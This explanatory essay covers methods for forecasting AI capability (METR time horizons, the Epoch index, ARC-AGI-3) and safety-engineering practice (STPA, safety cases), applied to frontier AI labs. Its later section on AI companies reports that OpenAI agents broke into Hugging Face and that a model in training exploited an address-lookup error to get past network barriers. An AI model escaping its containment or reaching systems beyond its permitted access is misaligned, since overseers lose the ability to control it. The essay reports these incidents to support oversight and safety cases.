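Dreyfus complained that calling something a first step assumes there is a last one. The brain's existence partly meets this objection because it shows that intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't show that today's methods lead there. The 10% figure is also less certain than the calculation suggests. It assumes that the right algorithm is as likely to be found with 10³⁰ to 10³³ operations as with 10⁴² to 10⁴⁵. Nothing in biology supports that assumption, and a different one would give a very different answer.

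Erdil's prediction about the order of events is more useful. Like Moravec, and for the same reason, he expects AI to match people last at perception and movement. He expects scientific reasoning to come earlier, although an influential 2023 study took scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist language models. So far he has been right. AI can now solve FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, but Brooks has yet to see a dexterous robot hand.

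Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, care only about future systems but refuse to predict when they will arrive. They explain why in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website. They agree that a trend line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they say nobody knows what abilities a given height on the line will correspond to. Their example is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers can forecast a model's perplexity quite well, but without building the model they can't tell what perplexity goes with good chess, let alone with the ability to kill everyone.

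Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figures could help people understand and pace progress. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to any attempt to infer abilities from these figures. The figures could still show whether progress was speeding up, which may be enough for pacing.

Their position has the same weakness as Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts, since the passing of time can't prove it wrong. It can support a general case for caution, but an official can't use it to judge whether a measure that takes four years will be ready in time.

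### What a solved test leaves out

AI's success on tests that were once hard may be weaker evidence of general progress than it seems, because researchers don't pick tests at random. A test on which every model scores zero for years helps no developer and attracts little attention, so researchers have a reason to prefer tasks where progress looks possible. Suppose there are 100 kinds of work, and AI will master 30 of them in the next two years. Researchers write tests for 20 kinds, and because they favour promising tasks, 15 of the 20 are among those AI will master. Two years later, AI passes 75% of the tests but can do only 30% of the kinds of work.

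The ARC tests are a partial exception. Their makers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, not tasks that AI is about to master. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each task in the previous version. However, the makers still need tasks that a computer can score. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

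In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Steve Newman adds that people discover the full difficulty of some problems only as they solve them, as happened with self-driving cars. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and until it can handle rubbish it won't drive enough miles to encounter a fire crew. Hardly anyone foresaw that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Because each success reveals more of the task, Newman expects forecasts based on current abilities to be too optimistic.

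Waymo's later progress shows that developers can sometimes reach a goal that kept moving further away, at least in selected cities. Newman also warned against the opposite mistake of overestimating how hard a task is. People once assumed that chess or a biology exam would require general intelligence, but machines managed both without it, so machines may learn to do a particular task much sooner than anyone expects.

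Even a perfect score may bring little practical benefit. TecStudio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 100% on ARC-AGI-3, scored 53 on an index of coding ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Users complained that on long tasks it stopped to ask odd questions and repeated steps in loops. An OpenAI employee said that some early reviewers had tried the model before last-minute changes, which may explain why they liked it more than the public did. Mowshowitz thought the model was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept using a rival. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI published no result for GDPval, its own test of tasks from paid work, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

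### Whether warnings will come in time

If clear warning signs always came well before the danger, officials could judge AI by its present performance and act when the signs appeared. Cotra and Narayanan disagree mainly about whether the signs will come that early. A sign is useful only if it leaves officials enough time to respond before the harm occurs.

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a randomised trial which finds that ordinary high-school students could make smallpox with an AI's help. He hoped earlier tests would have shown the ability growing, and said he would rather screen orders for the necessary materials than halt AI development. She pressed him on what to do if the very first trial produced this result. He conceded that some form of pause might then be justified, provided the evidence was strong and equally capable models weren't already free to download.

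Narayanan expects gradual change partly because he thinks AI agents need to learn by making mistakes in real organisations. Mistakes there are expensive and few people want to be the test subjects, which limits how fast the agents can learn. He also thinks that if change came without warning, it would most likely be because researchers had measured the wrong things. He objects that an argument for costly action without any measurable sign has the same structure as an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow. This objection is fair when people decline to give dates, but weaker when they can point to a measured trend.

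ARC-AGI-3 offers evidence on both sides. The best score took about four months to go from 0.50% to 30%, and less than six more weeks to pass 60%. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, any defence that took a year to build would have come too late. The rise was sudden partly because of a measurement fault, as Narayanan would expect, since the standard harness hid some of what Sol could do. But OpenAI explained this only five weeks before Astra appeared, so the explanation would have added little warning.

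The test is also relevant to Cotra's idea that fast learning could remove many faults at once. In 2025 she said she had looked for a good measure of how quickly models learn something new and hadn't found one. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, and Astra learned its games in fewer moves than most people. Narayanan had said that if skill at games carried over to open-ended tasks, it would be evidence against his speed limit. A model that solves every game but repeats itself without making progress on long jobs hasn't yet shown that its skill carries over.

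Cotra's greatest worry is that AI companies will use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research, so that outsiders see little change until very late. She asked Narayanan what he would think if he saw AI systems inside the companies leading teams and moving large sums of money. He said it would change his mind about much of what they had discussed. Both wanted companies to disclose this kind of information, which Narayanan considered a much lighter demand than restricting model releases.

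## The case for testing the whole system where it will be used

Safety engineers would want more than the invented car's record and rate of improvement before letting it carry passengers. Much of the record comes from older versions of the software, and the trend describes a series of versions, while a passenger rides in one version on particular streets. A month without faults isn't enough evidence either, because the dangerous situation may not have come up. The engineers want evidence that this version keeps the risk acceptably low in its intended operating domain. The evidence must cover everything that affects the risk, including the remote staff, the maintenance and the rules about when the car must stop.

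### Accidents in which nothing broke

One reason for this demand is that a system can cause an accident even when all its parts work as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The programmers had also set this part of the software to start running early, to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

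A safety feature contributed to a 2012 airliner crash in Moscow. The Tupolev had thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing. To prevent pilots from using them in the air, a system kept them shut until switches detected weight on the wheels. A soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches from activating. The pilots, expecting the reversers to open as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The plane sped up and hit an embankment.

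Engineers have traditionally estimated how often each part will fail and combined the estimates. This works if the parts operate independently and behave the same way together as they do alone. It doesn't cover cases like the lander, where no part failed, and it can mislead even when a part does fail. The maker of an aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the malfunction also cut off that system's power.

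Because of accidents like these, Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024), she urges engineers to shift their effort from making parts more reliable to keeping the system's behaviour within safe limits.

### From losses to constraints

Her method for finding those limits, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the harm and works back to its causes. The handbook demonstrates it on an aircraft's brakes.

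The analysts first list the *losses* that the people involved refuse to accept, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. Then they identify the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For example, an aircraft leaving the runway is a hazard. Brake failure is only one possible cause, and analysts who started there might overlook the others.

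Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. For the brakes, it includes the pilots, the braking computer and the wheels. The analysts then look for *unsafe control actions* by asking of each command whether it would be dangerous to:

- leave it out
- give it at all
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long

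The answer depends on the circumstances. Braking is necessary after landing but can be disastrous during take-off.

After that, the analysts look for causes. The braking computer might fail to brake after landing because its circuits failed. The wheel-speed reading can also drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is working, and the computer could then register that the aircraft had stopped. The analysts also consider people's actions, since a crew might leave a faulty braking computer switched on because their manual doesn't tell them to turn it off.

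The results become *constraints*, or rules that the design has to satisfy. For instance, the computer must brake within a set time after touchdown and must not brake during a normal take-off. Analysts following the handbook derive some constraints as soon as they have identified the hazards, and derive more from the unsafe control actions. The causes then show how to meet the constraints. In this case, the computer must not treat a momentary zero as proof that the aircraft has stopped.

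Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so their verdict needs outside confirmation. MIT's group for this work, PSAS, lists a 2024 evaluation in which experts from the American and European aviation regulators and NASA identified both benefits and limitations, though Thomas was a co-author. It also lists a 2025 thesis on plans for partly automated Japanese high-speed trains, in which Wataru Suzuki found that a train could depart with an undetected passenger between it and the platform doors even if every component was working.

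STPA finds ways an accident could happen, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are. An official deciding whether a vehicle may run still needs evidence that the constraints hold well enough.

### A safety case for a shuttle

Engineers in several industries bring this evidence together in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Standards for railways and cars already require safety cases, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015).

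Suppose a driverless shuttle is to replace a bus on a two-mile loop between a railway station and a hospital. It will run only in daylight and at no more than 15 mph. This is the part of its safety case that deals with the crossing outside the hospital:

| Part of the case | For the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Claim | With version 4 of its software, on this loop in daylight, the shuttle is at least as safe as the bus |
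| Argument | A hazard analysis found the serious ways it could hurt someone, and a constraint controls each one. At the crossing, it must be able to stop within the distance at which its sensors first detect a pedestrian |
| Evidence | Fully loaded on a wet track, it stops from 15 mph in 11 metres. At the crossing, its sensors detect pedestrians from 15 metres away |
| Assumption | Nothing blocks the sensors' view of the crossing |

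The 11 metres come from simple mechanics. At 15 mph the shuttle covers 6.7 metres a second. If the brakes take half a second to act, it travels 3.4 metres first, then another 7.5 metres while slowing by 3 metres per second every second. In general,

stopping distance = v × delay + v² / (2 × deceleration),

where v is the speed. The complete case would contain similar arguments about the doors, the traffic behind the shuttle, and what happens when it loses contact with the remote staff.

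The assumption is the weak point. If a delivery van parks beside the crossing, the sensors may not detect a pedestrian until the shuttle is 8 metres away. The shuttle will then hit someone even though its sensors, brakes and software all meet their specifications. The operator could ask the city to ban parking there, but the case would then depend on drivers obeying the ban. It would be better to slow the shuttle to 12 mph before the crossing, which cuts its stopping distance to about 7.5 metres.

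### When the software or the city changes

Suppose the operator keeps the 15 mph limit and gets the parking ban, and the developer then releases version 5. Standing passengers had been falling over, so the new version limits braking to 1.8 metres per second every second. Falls become rarer, and a chart of passenger injuries shows steady progress. But the shuttle now needs 16 metres to stop and detects pedestrians at 15 metres, so the old case no longer supports the claim.

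The survey of the crossing is still valid, and so are the tests of the doors if the update didn't affect them. The operator has to repeat the braking tests and anything that relies on them. A written argument helps because it records which evidence depends on which part of the system. In *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the MIT Energy Initiative lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the signs of a poor safety culture.

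When the shuttle moves to a new city, the software tests may still apply, but the survey of the old crossing does not. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about a third of the braking, so even version 4 needs 14.5 metres to stop. Hedges and parked vans also differ from one crossing to the next. If the same remote staff serve both cities, shuttles in the first city may have to wait longer for help, so that city's safety case needs another review even though nothing on its streets has changed.

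Language models raise the same problem when developers retrain them or connect them to new tools. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or a new connection increases the risk.

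### What a forecast is good for

The shuttle's operator can use a forecast to decide which evidence to collect next. If version 6 will probably handle darkness, the operator can book night tests and survey the street lighting now. But the expected abilities of version 6 don't justify running version 5 tonight.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses forecasts in this way when it sketches safety cases for models more advanced than any that exist. When it announced the work, it said that capability tests were enough for existing models because they lacked the abilities needed to cause certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control. Once a model has those abilities, its developer needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards would hold. A forecast of when models will reach that point indicates how soon the evidence for the new argument has to be ready.

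OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also creates deadlines for safeguards. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must have them during development too. If a model reaches one of these levels sooner than OpenAI forecast, the safeguards may not be ready.

### Three objections

The standard may delay systems that would save lives. Several things shorten the delay. A safety case can start with a small operating domain, so the shuttle can run by day while its operator collects evidence about running at night. The claim also compares the shuttle with the bus, so the shuttle doesn't have to be perfect. STPA can begin before anyone has built a prototype, which leaves less to do at the end. Some delay remains, however, and if the bus often injures people, it will keep injuring them during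 that time.

General-purpose AI models are harder to test this way because they have no fixed use. The same model may write a poem, repair a database and advise a patient within a minute. The developer can still limit what the model has access to, and justify those limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own good behaviour as its access grows. Limiting access no longer works if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run it without the limits.

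Tests before release can also miss rare faults, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, but if users give the model a million tasks a day, it will occur about ten times a day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a long-running model by the company's own staff revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. This supports testing in the real setting, provided access is narrow enough for the first failures to do little damage.

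Leveson herself makes the third objection, that people write safety cases to persuade. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that they look for evidence that supports their conclusion, and that reviewers share this bias. Regulators would also need an impractical level of expertise to judge each argument. She preferred fixed rules based on past experience, but there is little experience with a new kind of system.

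After a British military Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Leveson has also claimed that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling at sea is dangerous however it is regulated, so a comparison between industries can't show that safety cases made it more dangerous.

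The charge of bias is stronger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, accept this one as credible. Hobbs cites research suggesting that bias may be impossible to remove entirely. Developers can reduce it by looking for hazards before they write the argument, and by paying someone outside the team to find mistakes in it. Such a reviewer might have noticed the van by spending a morning at the hospital crossing.

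### Safety cases at AI companies

By 2025 leading AI companies commonly had general safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have them. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI proposed safety cases as a way to put these policies into practice. Anthropic has promised to describe in its published Risk Reports how it checks its training data against its written principles for Claude models.

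OpenAI moved towards safety cases in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first wanted more evidence from smaller runs, including evidence that its models behaved as intended.

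A month later, one of its assumptions failed. OpenAI relied on network barriers to keep models in training off the internet. On 20 September, a model got past them by exploiting an error in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Evidence about one model may therefore not carry over to a more capable successor.

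The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training. They recommend checking the training data, recording agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. A run should pause automatically if staff don't respond to a serious alert in time. Several senior managers would review each case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any of them could veto the run. The veto is a useful check, but the reviewers would all work for the company that wants the run to continue.

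By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify how anyone would enforce this.

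OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the other tests missed those gains too, a model could become much more capable without reaching the limit that would require its developer to produce new evidence.

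## How capability trends are measured and extended

METR's time horizon measures what AI models can do by comparing them with working people, which makes it a more useful measure of progress than perplexity. Many forecasts of AI progress now start from it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

### From stopwatch to trend line

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating one another's times. In the original set, the shortest tasks, such as spotting the shell script in a list of four files, took a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a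 factor of 30, took eight hours. When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. If nobody has finished a task under timed conditions, researchers estimate its length.

An AI model then attempts each task several times with the same tools that the people had, and every attempt either passes or fails. Models usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer:

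p = 1 / (1 + exp(β·log₂(t/h)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The term log₂(t/h) counts the doublings between the horizon and the task. For a task as long as the horizon it is zero, which makes p exactly one half. METR's software looks for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes only the scale of β.)

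Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% success horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes should succeed on 77% of attempts at 80-minute tasks, 65% at 160 minutes, 35% at 640 minutes and 23% at 1,280 minutes. The curve uses the logarithm of task length because success drops by a similar amount with each doubling. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success.

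METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. It weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 similar crossword puzzles together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. The slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the horizons together and hardly changes the slope.

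In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon is therefore not the length of time a model can work alone, though people often take it for that. The people timed are also new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

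### One model and three forecasts

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of tasks, and used it to estimate the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR also published three doubling times, each from a trend line with a different starting date. The table shows the horizons that result from putting 320 minutes and each doubling time into the growth formula used earlier for the invented car, with time counted from the release of Opus 4.5.

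| Models used for the line | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time until a horizon of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours | 14 months |

The last column uses 167 hours because that is about a month of full-time work. All three forecasts start from the same model and use the same method, differing only in the choice of start date, yet the highest is nearly five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two.

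In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the starting horizon matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3, and that factor stays the same however long the forecast. Kwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of uncertainty for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and needed about eight doublings to reach a month. Halving its horizon would delay that point by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

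The start date used to matter much less. When Kwa and colleagues began, they had horizons only for models from 2023 and 2024. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but they judged that so few points could not support a forecast. They therefore wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. The trend line for the recent models, extended backwards, agreed well with the older ones, and the doubling time was 191 days for the recent period and 212 days for the whole period. By January 2026, the doubling times for the two periods no longer agreed.

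Starting the trend line in 2019 uses the most data and makes sense if fast and slow periods average out over the years. Starting it in 2024 makes sense if a lasting change happened then. The most likely cause of such a change is training by trial and error on long tasks, which Kwa and colleagues thought could either keep speeding up progress or give a single boost that fades once researchers have made the easy gains. The line can't show which will happen, because it contains no information about what caused the change. The line since 2024 is also based on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. For the line since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, and that range alone puts the one-year forecast anywhere from 26 to 57 hours.

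Forecasters often compromise between the long-run trend and a possibly faster recent one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, did this in January 2026. The long-run trend implied that the best time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

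The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR moved to the enlarged task set, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, although neither model had changed. This made the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### Where the measurements run out

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. According to its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), the software subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β from the measure of fit, which made the fitted curves slightly too shallow.

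For a strong model, a shallower curve means a longer horizon. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at 9.9 hours when β is 0.6 and at 7.9 hours when β is 0.7. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figure for Opus 4.5 predates this correction. If that figure fell by the full 20%, the one-year forecasts would drop to about 74, 30 and 15 hours and every milestone would arrive four to nine weeks later, a small change compared with the effect of the start date.

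The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. The enlarged set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could actually take four. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, so the errors don't cancel out.

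Because there are so few long tasks, reasonable changes to the analysis can substantially shift the estimated time horizon of a leading model. METR tried several such changes on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
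| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's score falls even though its record improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve. The software therefore fits a shallow curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and the horizon shorter. The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of work. METR warns against relying on the exact figures for errors in task lengths,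 but all these results lie inside its confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why the top of that range is so high. METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, because the failures show where its ability ends. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit.

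The task set could do little to distinguish the three one-year forecasts for Opus 4.5's successors. If all 31 long tasks count as 16-hour tasks and β stays at 0.6, a model with a 19-hour horizon would solve about 17 of them, one with a 37-hour horizon about 21, and one with a 93-hour horizon about 25. Chance in which tasks METR included can shift such counts by two or three. A fivefold difference in horizon would therefore appear as a difference of eight tasks, most of which nobody has timed.

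METR's progress report for February, METR (2026), describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. All three January forecasts were above that limit, so the tasks used that month could not reliably show which was right.

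*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November, also says that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account of the update in *MIT Technology Review*. METR added tasks far longer than any in the old set, along with more open-ended ones that require judgement. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

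### Many tests on one scale

Like METR's old set, most AI tests cover only a limited range of difficulty. Two models can both score zero on a hard test, or nearly full marks on an easy one, even when one is much better than the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method.

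They assume that one number, C, describes each model's capability and another, D, describes each test's difficulty. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where α sets how sharply scores on that test respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link them. If an old model and a middling one share an easy test, and the middling one shares a hard test with a new model, the formula places all three on one scale.

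The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every C and D increases by the same amount, or if every C and D doubles while every α halves. Ho and colleagues therefore used WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to set both the zero and the unit. Epoch's public index rescales the numbers again to make them easier to read.

Differences between scores on the index are therefore meaningful, but ratios aren't, as with degrees Celsius. A model with 150 points isn't twice as capable as one with 75. On any one test, gaining a given number of points always multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale. On a test with an α of 2, that would triple the odds, raising a 10% chance of a right answer to 25%, a 50% chance to 75%, and a 90% chance to 96%. The effect would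 be larger or smaller on a test with a different α. A point doesn't represent any particular skill, and no list exists of what a model can do at each level.

Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting the numbers by comparing familiar models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so half a unit is about half the distance between them. They also found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, a yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. This supports METR's finding of fast growth, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures depend largely on tasks that a computer can score.

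A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model, but say they chose one for simplicity. They also think the formula probably overstates the difficulty of the newest tests, because hardly any models have scored well on them yet.

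### Asking what still holds AI back

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried an approach that doesn't need a single scale. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues start from what AI systems still can't do and look for signs that each limitation is going away. They judged that in September 2025 AI lacked the general abilities needed to automate intellectual work on a large scale. It performed poorly on certain kinds of task, wasn't reliable enough, adapted badly and had few original insights.

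One study used published research, expert interviews and a workshop to develop eight indicators of progress against the limitations of AI systems. It assesses the evidence so far for each indicator, suggests what further evidence would help, and considers what is likely to remove each limitation. Most progress has come from using more computing power, which the researchers expect to continue. If more computing power can remove a limitation, forecasters can extend a known trend, but they have no such trend for limitations that require a new research idea.

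This approach is useful because one remaining weakness can prevent a system from doing a whole job. If a job needs all four of the missing abilities, their average could rise from 25% to 75% while the system still couldn't do the job, because one ability had not improved at all.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the four limitations are changing at different speeds. Using a computer by looking at the screen is one of the weak kinds of task, and METR found that its time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If screen use improved at the same rate as software since 2023, it would be about two years behind. Adaptability seems to have improved much faster, judging by the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Reliability improved too, with the horizon for 80% success growing about as fast as the horizon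 for 50% success up to early 2025, though from a much lower level.

Original insight is the hardest to judge. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, yet it produced no useful designs when METR asked for new tests. Forecasters cannot extend a trend from a result of zero. The method can roughly estimate when some limitations will be overcome, but not others. It also depends on experts noticing every limitation that matters, and some appear only when a system is given a new kind of work, as Steve Newman's robot athlete illustrates.

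### What an extended trend assumes

Every such forecast assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues noted that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and they were unsure whether it could grow by many more factors of ten in the next five years. They expected this to slow the growth in time horizons somewhat, with better algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown.

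The drivers of progress can also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to researchers using AI. If the acceleration continues, a trend line fitted to earlier years will be too low. But the finding covers only one company and relies on that company's index.

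A forecast also assumes that the measure means the same thing at higher values. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so part of the growth since then came from passing through this easier range. That can't explain all the growth, because horizons also rose above that range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 113 days.

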